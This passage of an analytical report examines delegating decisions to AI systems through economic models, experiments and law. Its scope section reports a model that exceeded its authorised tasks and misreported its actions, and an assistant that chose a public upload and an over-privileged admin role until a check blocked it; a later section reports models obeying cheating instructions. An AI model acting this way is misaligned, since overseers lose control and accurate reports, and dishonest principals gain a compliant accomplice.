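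Rigidity is not always a fault, since owners might be glad that a system refused to compromise over contaminated food. The models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and Park used simple prompts, so larger systems with more information about the company might respond differently. The result matters more for decisions that reasonable companies make differently. A company that takes recommendations from one vendor's system all year will absorb some of the vendor's priorities without any manager deciding that it should.

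The director can partly remedy this with little effort by adding three more suppliers, drawn at random from those the software left out. The best of the six will then be worth about 86 to her on average. The random sample would also show her whether the software keeps leaving out suppliers she would have preferred.

### When the system goes beyond its scope

Limits on an agent's discretion help only if the agent keeps to them. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels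 GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could be unsafe.

The same model had become less likely to give up on a hard task. Jain said it was difficult to balance the two, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This is because an obstacle and a limit can look alike to a model working on a task. Anthropic gives two examples from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. When an employee asked it to arrange read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control. Both actions would have completed the task, but the automated check blocked them.

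The earlier, fairly reassuring calculation about a manager who ignores his cap doesn't carry over to AI agents. The manager could only order too much garden furniture, and never by more than his bias, however often he ignored the cap. An AI agent that leaves its scope may do something entirely different. Suppose it saves the chain £20 a task, and an action outside its scope costs £20,000 on average. Delegating to it is worthwhile only if it oversteps less than once in 1,000 tasks. If it oversteps once in 500, the chain loses £20 a task. An agent that often stops to ask might save only £15 a task, but if it oversteps once in 5,000 tasks, the chain gains £11 a task.

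The inaccurate reports are probably the more serious problem for a superior, because she cannot correct what she never hears about. The sales director can compare the manager's order with the supplier's invoice. A superior overseeing an AI agent needs a log the agent cannot alter, or a limit that does not depend on its cooperation, such as an account without delete permission.

The case shows that obedience can get worse as capability improves, so a previous model's good behavior is not enough reason to assume that a new model will obey. It does not show that systems already in use often exceed their scope, because none of these news reports gives a failure rate and OpenAI found the problem before the model reached the public.

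### What recent proposals ask of the superior

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out questions that people should answer before delegating to an AI agent, including whether they can verify the result and whether they can undo it. If software can check a mathematical proof, they need little trust in the agent that wrote it. Open-ended research is harder to verify, so it needs either a trusted agent or labor-intensive oversight. Sending an email calls for tighter control than drafting one, because a sent email can't be taken back.

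They also ask how many AI agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing too much, a question managers have long asked about human staff. The decline among Anthropic's testers after 50 requests suggests that the number may be small for routine approvals.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn about long chains, in which one agent delegates to another. They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them, which is close to Simon's area of acceptance. If every agent in a chain carries out whatever is not expressly forbidden, a small misunderstanding can pass from one agent to the next. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving what the superior meant, only about 77% of requests will still have their intended meaning after five handovers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents that sometimes question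 an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. They propose a design framework but have not shown that superiors who follow it get better results.

Commercial products already contain parts of this. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how users set rules for what continuously running agents may do on their own, and how the agents go through a separate check before they act.

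A superior can also adjust an agent's authority as evidence about it accumulates. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats this as a choice of weight between 0 and 1:

decision = weight × AI recommendation + (1 − weight) × reference recommendation.

The reference comes from a method the organisation has already validated. If the AI recommends a stock of 0.8, the chain's usual method gives 0.5 and the weight on the AI's recommendation is 0.3, the director orders 0.59. Dixon's rule updates the weight as the evidence about the AI's reliability changes. It relies mainly on outside validation and only slightly on the confidence the AI reports. This is sensible because a biased adviser would otherwise gain influence by sounding sure.

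Dixon tested the rule against five simpler ones in simulations and on historical market data. Dixon's rule scored highest when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that moved quickly back towards the reference did best. But the score measured the objective that Dixon's rule is designed to maximise, which gave that rule an advantage. No managers took part in the tests.

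A weighted average also works only for quantities. An action like deleting a database can't be averaged with leaving it alone, so the director has to grant or refuse permission. If she can tolerate one violation in 1,000 tasks, she needs about 3,000 tasks without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. By then the vendor may well have replaced the model, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason not to count those tasks toward the new model's record.

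## Motivation, commitment and blame when the decision goes to an AI system

A branch manager who expects the sales director to overrule him may stop looking for new ideas, and he may accept lower pay in return for getting his way. Neither is true of software, which gives the same output however often the director overrules it. The reasons for delegating a decision that she could make well herself may therefore not apply when the agent is an AI system.

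### Whom the right to decide motivates

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) starts from Aghion and Tirole's model of initiative but replaces the informed superior with an AI system. The system finds the best option for the principal with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. A person can also search, and the principal gives either the person or the system the right to decide. The system searches equally well with or without that right, so the right motivates only the person.

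Suppose the hardware chain buys such a system to look for new sidelines. The numbers are the same as in the earlier example. Each side gets 1 from its own favourite, the manager's favourite earns the chain 0.9 (alpha), and the chain's favourite gives the manager 0.5 (beta). An effort of e costs the manager e²/2.

If the system decides, the manager makes the same effort as when the director kept the decision, e = 1 − E. The chain then earns

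E + 0.9(1 − E)².

If the manager decides, he can fall back on the system's suggestion, so he chooses e = 1 − 0.5E. The chain then earns

0.9(1 − 0.5E) + 0.5E².

With no system, the manager makes a full effort and the chain earns 0.90. With a system that finds the answer 40% of the time, the chain earns 0.724 if the system decides and 0.80 if the manager does, as calculated earlier. Let E be how often the system finds the answer. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the system should decide only if 0.4E² is greater than 0.35E, so E must be above 87.5%. Letting the system decide is better than having no system only if 0.9E² is greater than 0.8E, so E must be above about 89%.

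The working paper by Athey and colleagues also gives a simplified condition, which implies that the system should decide in this example for any value of E. That condition appears to invert the ratio of the two efforts, because the paper's own payoffs lead to the thresholds given here.

The chain does better without a 40% system only because the manager can easily find the answer alone. If the search were twice as hard for him, he would find his favourite half the time without the system, and the chain would earn 0.45. The same system would then raise the chain's earnings to 0.60 if he decided and to 0.562 if the system did. The system would be worth having at any E, but it should still decide only if E is above 87.5%.

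Athey and colleagues find that a principal may even want a biased system. Suppose the manager decides, his effort costs e²/2 again and E is 0.4. The chain adjusts the system so that it suggests a sideline worth 0.8 to the chain but only 0.1 to him. He now gains less from relying on the system, so he raises his effort from 0.8 to 0.96, and the chain's earnings rise from 0.80 to about 0.877. Athey and colleagues call such a system an "antagonistic" AI. In this example, the chain would earn even more by switching it off.

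The paper contains no data, and it assumes that the system suggests nothing when it has found nothing. Real software often makes a suggestion anyway, so the manager also has to work out when to ignore it. That makes his effort more valuable than the model implies. On the other hand, the model does not count the value of the time he saves by searching less, which he could spend serving customers.

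If the software does all the searching, the director has no need to encourage initiative by handing over the decision. She can overrule the sidelines it proposes whenever she knows better, without making its next proposal any worse. Encouraging initiative is then a reason to leave decisions to the people who work alongside an AI system, but not to the system itself.

The same is true of the staff rota. The branch manager would accept £3,000 a year less in pay if he could set it himself. If software sets it the way the director likes, the chain gains £1,000 a year but has to pay the manager £3,000 more.

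### Keeping people in practice

Barnard thought that leaving decisions to subordinates develops their competence. A foreman who chooses lathes gets better at choosing them and may one day run the plant. If the plant manager gives the choice to software, the foreman loses that practice. The software may not improve with practice unless its vendor uses the records to train a later version.

Much of the debate about this loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software ran only on some days. The study compared how 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000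 colonoscopies, worked without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A change in the patients is a more serious possibility. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it before. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, though this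 difference could be due to chance. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

If the software did cause the fall, it may have done so by making the doctors less motivated and less focused. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was helping them. That would be a loss of effort, as in Athey and colleagues' model, more than of the competence Barnard had in mind. The doctors probably still knew how to recognize an adenoma, since they had 27.6 years of experience on average and the study followed them for only a few months.

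In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether detection software has any effect on doctors' performance after they stop using it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

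| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with little experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software but showed no clear sign of having learned from it. Three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate change.

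Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and suggest that the decline may disappear once the software is removed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with such software performed better later, though the study included only six doctors.

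In all these studies, doctors still searched the bowel themselves and decided what to remove. If a system made the decision alone, doctors would get no practice, and these studies don't show how quickly their skill would then decline.

An organisation can still weigh the loss. Suppose stock-ordering software saves the chain £40,000 a year, but once every five years it fails in the busy season and branch managers have to place the orders. The failure costs £150,000 if they are out of practice and £50,000 if they are not. With managers out of practice, the software is worth £10,000 a year on average. If placing one order in ten keeps them in practice, the chain gives up £4,000 of the yearly saving, but the software is worth £26,000 a year on average. This calculation leaves out the benefit to future directors, who will find it easier to judge whether such software is working well if they have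 ordered stock themselves.

### Whether a program can bind its owner

A superior may also delegate to make a promise or a threat credible. A program could serve this purpose better than a person, because it follows its rule even when that hurts its owner.

Suppose the hardware chain and one rival are the only sellers of heaters in a town. Each sells ten a day if their prices are equal, and loses one sale a day to the other for every £1 its price is higher. If both set their prices freely, each ends up adding £10 to the cost of a heater and earns £100 a day. Now suppose the chain uses a program that always adds £15. The rival does best to add £12.50, since it can raise its price and still gain customers. Customers now pay more at both shops, so the chain earns £112.50 a day despite selling only 7.5 heaters on average, and the rival earns £156.25.

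The chain benefits only if the rival believes that the program will keep adding £15. Once he has raised his price, the chain would prefer to add £11.25, which would earn it about £14 a day more until he responded. If he expects the chain to make this change, he won't raise his price as much.

One solution is a slow program. If the chain's program can change prices only on Mondays and the rival can change his at any time, the rival can safely charge more for the rest of the week and respond at once if the chain lowers its price the next Monday. A pricing program that reacts within seconds is more useful for many purposes, but it commits its owner to less.

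The obvious objection is that an owner who can retrain a system, or give it new instructions in a sentence, is no more bound than if she set the prices herself. McCallum's complaint about central banks applies here as well, since the temptation to change the price becomes a temptation to change the program.

The commitment becomes credible if changing the program takes time and the rival can see the change coming. Suppose the chain must announce a new rule a day in advance. If it announces it will add £11.25, the rival will add about £10.63 from the same day, and the chain will earn about £105 a day instead of £112.50, so it has no reason to change the rule. A penalty can also work if it is larger than what the chain would gain before the rival responded. For example, the chain could leave a deposit with a third party who keeps it if the rule changes early.

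The rival also has to check that the published program really sets the prices, and that the chain is not getting round it with vouchers at the till. Checking is much easier with a rule such as "cost plus £15" than with a large language model. The model's owner may add private instructions, its vendor may replace it with a new version, and even a rival who could read every number inside it would still struggle to predict its prices. A less capable program may therefore make a better commitment.

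Published programs can also respond to one another. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described this in 2004 as "program equilibrium". Suppose two firms each earn 3 if both advertise lightly and 1 if both advertise heavily. If only one advertises heavily, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each firm therefore earns more by advertising heavily, whatever the other does. But each could publish a program that advertises lightly if the other firm's program is identical to it, and heavily otherwise. A firm that then changed its program would earn at most 1 instead of 3. This works only if neither firm can replace its program after the two have been compared.

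Human delegates can help in bargaining even when they cannot serve as a commitment. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found in *Strategic delegation* that proposers who used such a delegate got a larger share. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) suggest in *Shifting the Blame* that this may be because rejecting the offer would also cost the delegate his payment. A program has no earnings to lose, so an owner who bargains through software may lose this advantage.

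Fershtman and Gneezy also found that responders got less when they delegated and the proposer could not observe it, because proposers thought the delegate would accept a tougher offer. Likewise, if an owner keeps her software's instructions secret, others may expect the software to give in.

### A system with no stake of its own

When the sales director's brother bid to refit the shops, she could restore the other bidders' confidence by leaving the choice to an impartial colleague. She might prefer to use software, which has no family ties or financial interest in the outcome. But if she picks the software and writes its instructions, the other firms have much the same reason not to bid. She could instruct it to favour firms within five miles, knowing that her brother's is the only one. In Athey and colleagues' model, an owner can have a reason to choose a biased system, the antagonistic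 AI, even when she has no relative to help.

Someone who does not share her interest in the outcome therefore has to choose the system and set the criteria, preferably before anyone knows who will bid. The vendor should have no interest in the outcome either. The bidders are then relying mainly on the independence of the people who set the system up, as they would in an ordinary recusal.

One advantage of software over an impartial colleague is that outsiders can test it repeatedly. They can give it the same 100 sets of bids twice, changing only the firms' names, whereas a colleague would soon notice that he had seen the bids before. If the brother's bid wins 60 times under his own name and 40 times under another, the name probably affects the result. But this test would not detect the five-mile rule, which does not depend on names, so the bidders also need to see the criteria.

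### Passing on the blame

A principal may also delegate a decision because she wants the benefit of a selfish choice without taking responsibility for it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal could avoid refusing the recipient herself by hiring the agent most likely to keep the money for her.

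Bartling and Fischbacher measured how much blame a principal escapes by delegating. Students in Zurich, in groups of four, had 20 points to divide. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave 9 each to the principal and the agent and 1 each to the two receivers. The principal could choose a split or leave the choice to the agent. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the other players. In another version, the principal could delegate to a die that produced the unfair split 40% of the time.

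| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the principal | Average points taken from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The principal chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The principal delegated and the agent chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The principal chose it when she could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The principal delegated to the die and it came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to the agent reduced the principal's punishment for an unfair split by about 70%. It was also her most profitable option, earning her 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split herself and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Principals seem to have understood this, since only 17% delegated when the receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. In a version with ten rounds, principals delegated more as they gained experience, with the share rising from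 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

Delegating to the die reduced the principal's punishment by only about 36%. An AI system resembles the die in having nothing to lose, but it resembles a person in choosing between options. The principal also controls what the system is told, which should make her more responsible for its choices than for the roll of a die. If people agree, delegating to software will be a poor way to shift blame. But a company that blames its software can often also blame the people at the vendor that supplied it.

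Leaders have passed blame to subordinates for centuries. Mitchell's *Principals, agents, and passing the buck* gives the example of Cesare Borgia, who in 1502 used a minister to carry out cruel measures and then had him executed. More recently, the head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible for the software that let the company's cars cheat in emissions tests. A newspaper investigation later found that the engineers had sought approval from top managers from the beginning. An AI system cannot give evidence in its own defence, but a record of its instructions might serve the same purpose.

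### Cheating through a machine

People may also delegate to spare their own conscience, even if nobody would punish them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned between one and six US cents for each, depending on the number reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

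| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who tell a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 know that this is a lie. Turning a dial towards profit lets people get much the same result without spelling it out, and they may not even think of it as asking for false reports. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

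An AI system's lack of interests does not make its decisions impartial. The machine cheated on behalf of people who had a stake in the money, although it had none itself.

When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die task, they did not request clearly more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a task about declaring income for tax, people who instructed machines wanted them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% for those who instructed human agents.

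Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models obeyed about 95% of them in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. Suppose a quarter of principals ask for full cheating. If human agents obey a third of these requests, about 8% of tasks end in full cheating. If AI agents obey 95%, about 24% do, even though the principals are equally honest in both cases.

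Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. The most effective warning expressly prohibited false reports of die rolls and came at the end of each user's request. A general reminder about honesty helped less. This is inconvenient for companies, because they cannot write a separate prohibition for every way of cheating.

The four models in these tests (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024, so the obedience rates may not hold for current systems. The stakes were also only a few cents. The effect of the dial will probably last longer than the obedience rates, because it depends on how people behave when they can leave the unpleasant details to someone else.

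### Why escaping blame does not justify delegation

A director who delegates an unfair decision to escape blame does not lack ability, since she knows enough to make it herself. But the sorting test is whether she should leave the decision to someone else, and the prospect of escaping blame does not show that she should. The chain gets better sidelines if she delegates to encourage the manager's initiative, and more bids if she steps aside from her brother's bid. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the agent knew no more than the principal and earned the same as she did from either split, so he had no way to improve the decision, and delegating to him mainly changed who was punished for it.

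The receivers in that experiment were hardly worse off on average when the principal could delegate. They got the fair split 61% of the time, compared with 63% when she could not. Many agents probably chose the fair split to avoid being punished themselves. An AI system has no points to lose, so if receivers direct their anger at it instead of its owner, they no longer deter anyone from choosing the unfair split.

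Shifting blame may sometimes help an organisation. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consulting firm that offers interim managers to companies in trouble. These managers make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders start "untainted". If a plant has to close, the remaining staff may work better under someone who did not announce the closure. But the company's benefit depends on the closure being right, and the owners should be willing to defend it themselves. The interim manager also knows what he is being paid for and can refuse to close a plant that ought to stay open. Software that selects plants for closure has not agreed to such a role, and the staff can reasonably ask who chose its criteria.

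An organisation can make this kind of delegation harder by requiring the person in charge to write down exactly what the system should do. In Köbis and colleagues' first study, participants who had to write such instructions were honest about 75% of the time, five times as often as those who only had to set a dial.

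## Decisions that an office-holder may not hand on

If the law gives a prosecutor personally the decision whether to charge a suspect, he is not allowed to pass it to the justice minister, a retired judge or a computer program, even if he is overworked and has good practical reasons to do so. The minister in the earlier example had no right to decide whether to prosecute a banker. The prosecutor has that right, but it does not include a right to give the decision away. He may therefore lack both the ability to decide well and the authority to delegate the decision.

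### Why a delegate may not delegate

The Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* holds that someone who was delegated a power cannot delegate it further. When a legislature gives a power to a particular body, it has chosen that body, not anyone the body might appoint. In *Delegation of Functions*, Hutchings (2016) sees the English rule as protecting both democratic accountability and sound decision-making, since whoever holds a power must consider the question herself.

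A dock labour board let a disciplinary committee dismiss a docker named Vine. In the 1950s, the House of Lords held the dismissal void, whether or not the committee was right about Vine, because the power to dismiss him belonged to the board and nothing allowed the board to pass it on.

The maxim is only a presumption, and a legislature can allow further delegation. Some legislatures state the limit expressly. Under Australia's general law on interpreting statutes, for example, a minister who delegates a power to her department head does not thereby allow him to delegate it to his assistant.

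An older rule, stated by the Roman jurist Ulpian, is that nobody can transfer more right to another than he has himself. If the sales director of the hardware chain may approve discounts of up to 20%, she cannot authorise a branch manager to give 30%, even if the board lets her delegate freely. A customer who receives 30% may still be able to hold the chain to it if the chain made it appear that the manager had the authority, but the director has exceeded her powers either way.

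Software makes it easy to overlook that office-holders cannot delegate authority they do not have. A director who may spend £10,000 can give an AI agent a company card with a £100,000 limit, and no computer will block the spending that she had no right to allow.

### Acting in the minister's name

In 1942 the British government requisitioned a factory belonging to Carltona, a food manufacturer. An assistant secretary had made the decision, and the company argued that the minister responsible had never considered it. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that government would stop if ministers had to make every decision that statutes assign to them personally, so the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and for choosing an official too junior for the task.

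Strictly speaking, no delegation takes place under this "Carltona principle". Courts have extended similar reasoning to bodies outside central government. Hutchings describes a 2014 case about the conservators of the River Cam, who meet only four times a year. The High Court accepted that they could leave prosecutions under their by-laws, but not broad policy, to their river manager, partly because they could not practically meet about each prosecution and partly because a court would still decide whether the accused was guilty.

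Although the rule concerns authority, the conservators' lack of time mattered in that case as evidence of what Parliament must have intended. Senior judges have also held that convenience does not excuse a delegation that Parliament did not allow.

Some decisions are too serious for others to make on a minister's behalf under the Carltona principle. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. In 2020 the Supreme Court held the order invalid because the Secretary of State should have considered the matter himself, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Parliament passed an Act in 2023 to reverse the ruling.

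### When help with the work becomes delegation

An office-holder who may not delegate a decision can still have help with it, but it can be hard to say when the helpers have in effect made the decision. The Court of Appeal faced this question in 2011, after the cabinet of Stratford-on-Avon's district council decided that all newly licensed taxis must be accessible to wheelchairs. A committee had studied the matter in detail and recommended the policy. The cabinet could lawfully rely on that work, but the court found its decision flawed because it had received too little information to judge the recommendation. The court said that cabinet members did not have to examine every fact and argument, but someone had to tell them the main lines of the debate. The policy survived only because the taxi firm that challenged it had waited too long to do so.

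The court looked at what the cabinet knew when it voted and treated as irrelevant the fact that others had done nearly all the work. Its test would rule out rubber-stamping as this report uses the term. Other courts have required less. In a 1976 case that Hutchings discusses, the Greater London Council let cinemas show any film that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. The council had never banned such a film, but its rules allowed it to, and the Court of Appeal held that this unused power was enough to keep the decision with the council.

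### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give her own view and to contest the decision.

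The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having a clerk confirm whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions while it only supplied information.

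If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's claim that it had decided nothing, the woman could not have got a full explanation from anyone, because only SCHUFA, and not the lender, knew how the score came about. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

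In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, but SCHUFA's software had much of the real authority. The judgment attaches legal duties to real authority, whereas the English court in the cinema case accepted a formal veto as sufficient. The rules' different purposes may partly explain this contrast. The English rule determines whether a public body has used its power validly, while Article 22 protects an individual who needs to know whom to question.

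The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly", and refusal rates alone cannot settle the question. Suppose a lender refuses 98 out of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may simply be following the score, or they may have checked every applicant's payslips and agreed with it. An inspector could find out which by giving them the same application twice, some months apart, first with a high score and then with a low one.

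#### Attempts to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* explains that a company could then use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would move away from a general ban.

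The member states, which negotiate in the Council, resisted part of the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The next draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition with its limited exceptions. But it also added a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts, under which an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if it could be made another way. On this point, the two versions therefore differ less than the reactions to them suggest. The hardware chain could then let software approve a customer's instalment plan for a kitchen, although a clerk could easily do it.

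Article 22 has not changed yet. The member states agreed on a position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, and Parliament should agree on its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The final wording still depends on negotiations between the member states, Parliament and the Commission (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026).

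### Human oversight and human decisions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other cases, the article aims to ensure that a person can intervene if they want to, but does not require a person to make the decision.

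The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament and the Council adopted the delay in June 2026, and Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent* (2026) confirms that it is in force. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as lifts and toys, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*. In the meantime, an employee in Lyon dismissed by her employer's software can rely on Article 22 but not on Article 14.

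California has gone further for decisions to dismiss or discipline employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to make these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate its output from the underlying information or from other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) adds that an employer cannot use output that the reviewer does not corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on the system and whom to ask about it.

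National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. If a reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the report against her.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he agreed employers could harm workers with such tools, but thought the bill burdened firms that used "even the most innocuous" ones. The new Act leaves out hiring and promotion. California also barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Lawyers there may not hand core work such as drafting briefs entirely to AI, according to Engadget's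 *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

#### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty. It did not define control or give either country a way to check what the other had built.

The statement would not rule out Eisenhower's advance instructions, since the commanders who received them were human. It also does not clearly cover the software that warns of an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning and no other information keeps formal authority over the launch but may have very little real authority. The promise is probably still worth having, because it would at least exclude a machine that could launch by itself.

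### The argument from accountability

One reason for all these limits is that AI systems make mistakes. But people make mistakes too, and a limit that rests only on error rates should lapse once software does better. Anyone who wants the limits to last needs another argument, and the usual one appeals to accountability:

1. People whom a decision seriously affects have a claim to reasons for it and to someone who answers for it.
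2. An AI system cannot give reasons, or answer for a decision, in the sense that this claim requires.
3. So a person must make the decision.

The claim to reasons is plausible for serious decisions, such as a dismissal or a prison sentence, but hardly for trivial ones. Even for serious decisions, the law often ignores it. An English jury gives no reasons for convicting, and no juror has to defend the verdict. Most American employers, including those in California, can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason. Once the new Act applies, a Californian manager will still be able to dismiss a clerk on a whim, but not on a system's uncorroborated score. This could be sensible, because a faulty system may affect thousands of people rather than one clerk, but that argument rests on the scale of errors, not on a claim to reasons. The jury example suggests that people can always claim some fair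 way to challenge a decision, which criminal defendants get through the judge's directions and the right to appeal.

#### Whether software can give reasons

An explanation counts as a reason here only if it describes what actually led to the decision, in a form the person affected can dispute. Simple software can meet this standard better than most people. A lender whose software adds up points for income, debts and missed payments can tell an applicant exactly why she fell three points short.

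The Court of Justice considered a more complicated system in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. Software can test such a change by rerunning the case with, for example, a higher income, and can do so more reliably than a loan officer can rerun his own judgement.

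People also misreport their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most preferred those on the right, but they talked about quality and none mentioned position. A large language model can give an equally convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer. So this half of the premise is true of some AI systems, false of others, and partly true of people.

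#### Whether software can answer for a decision

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in 2007. Someone is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, if they must explain and justify their conduct to it, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. An AI system can respond to questions, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose. If it makes a mistake, its vendor can retrain it, which may prevent a repeat but does not hold anyone accountable for the mistake.

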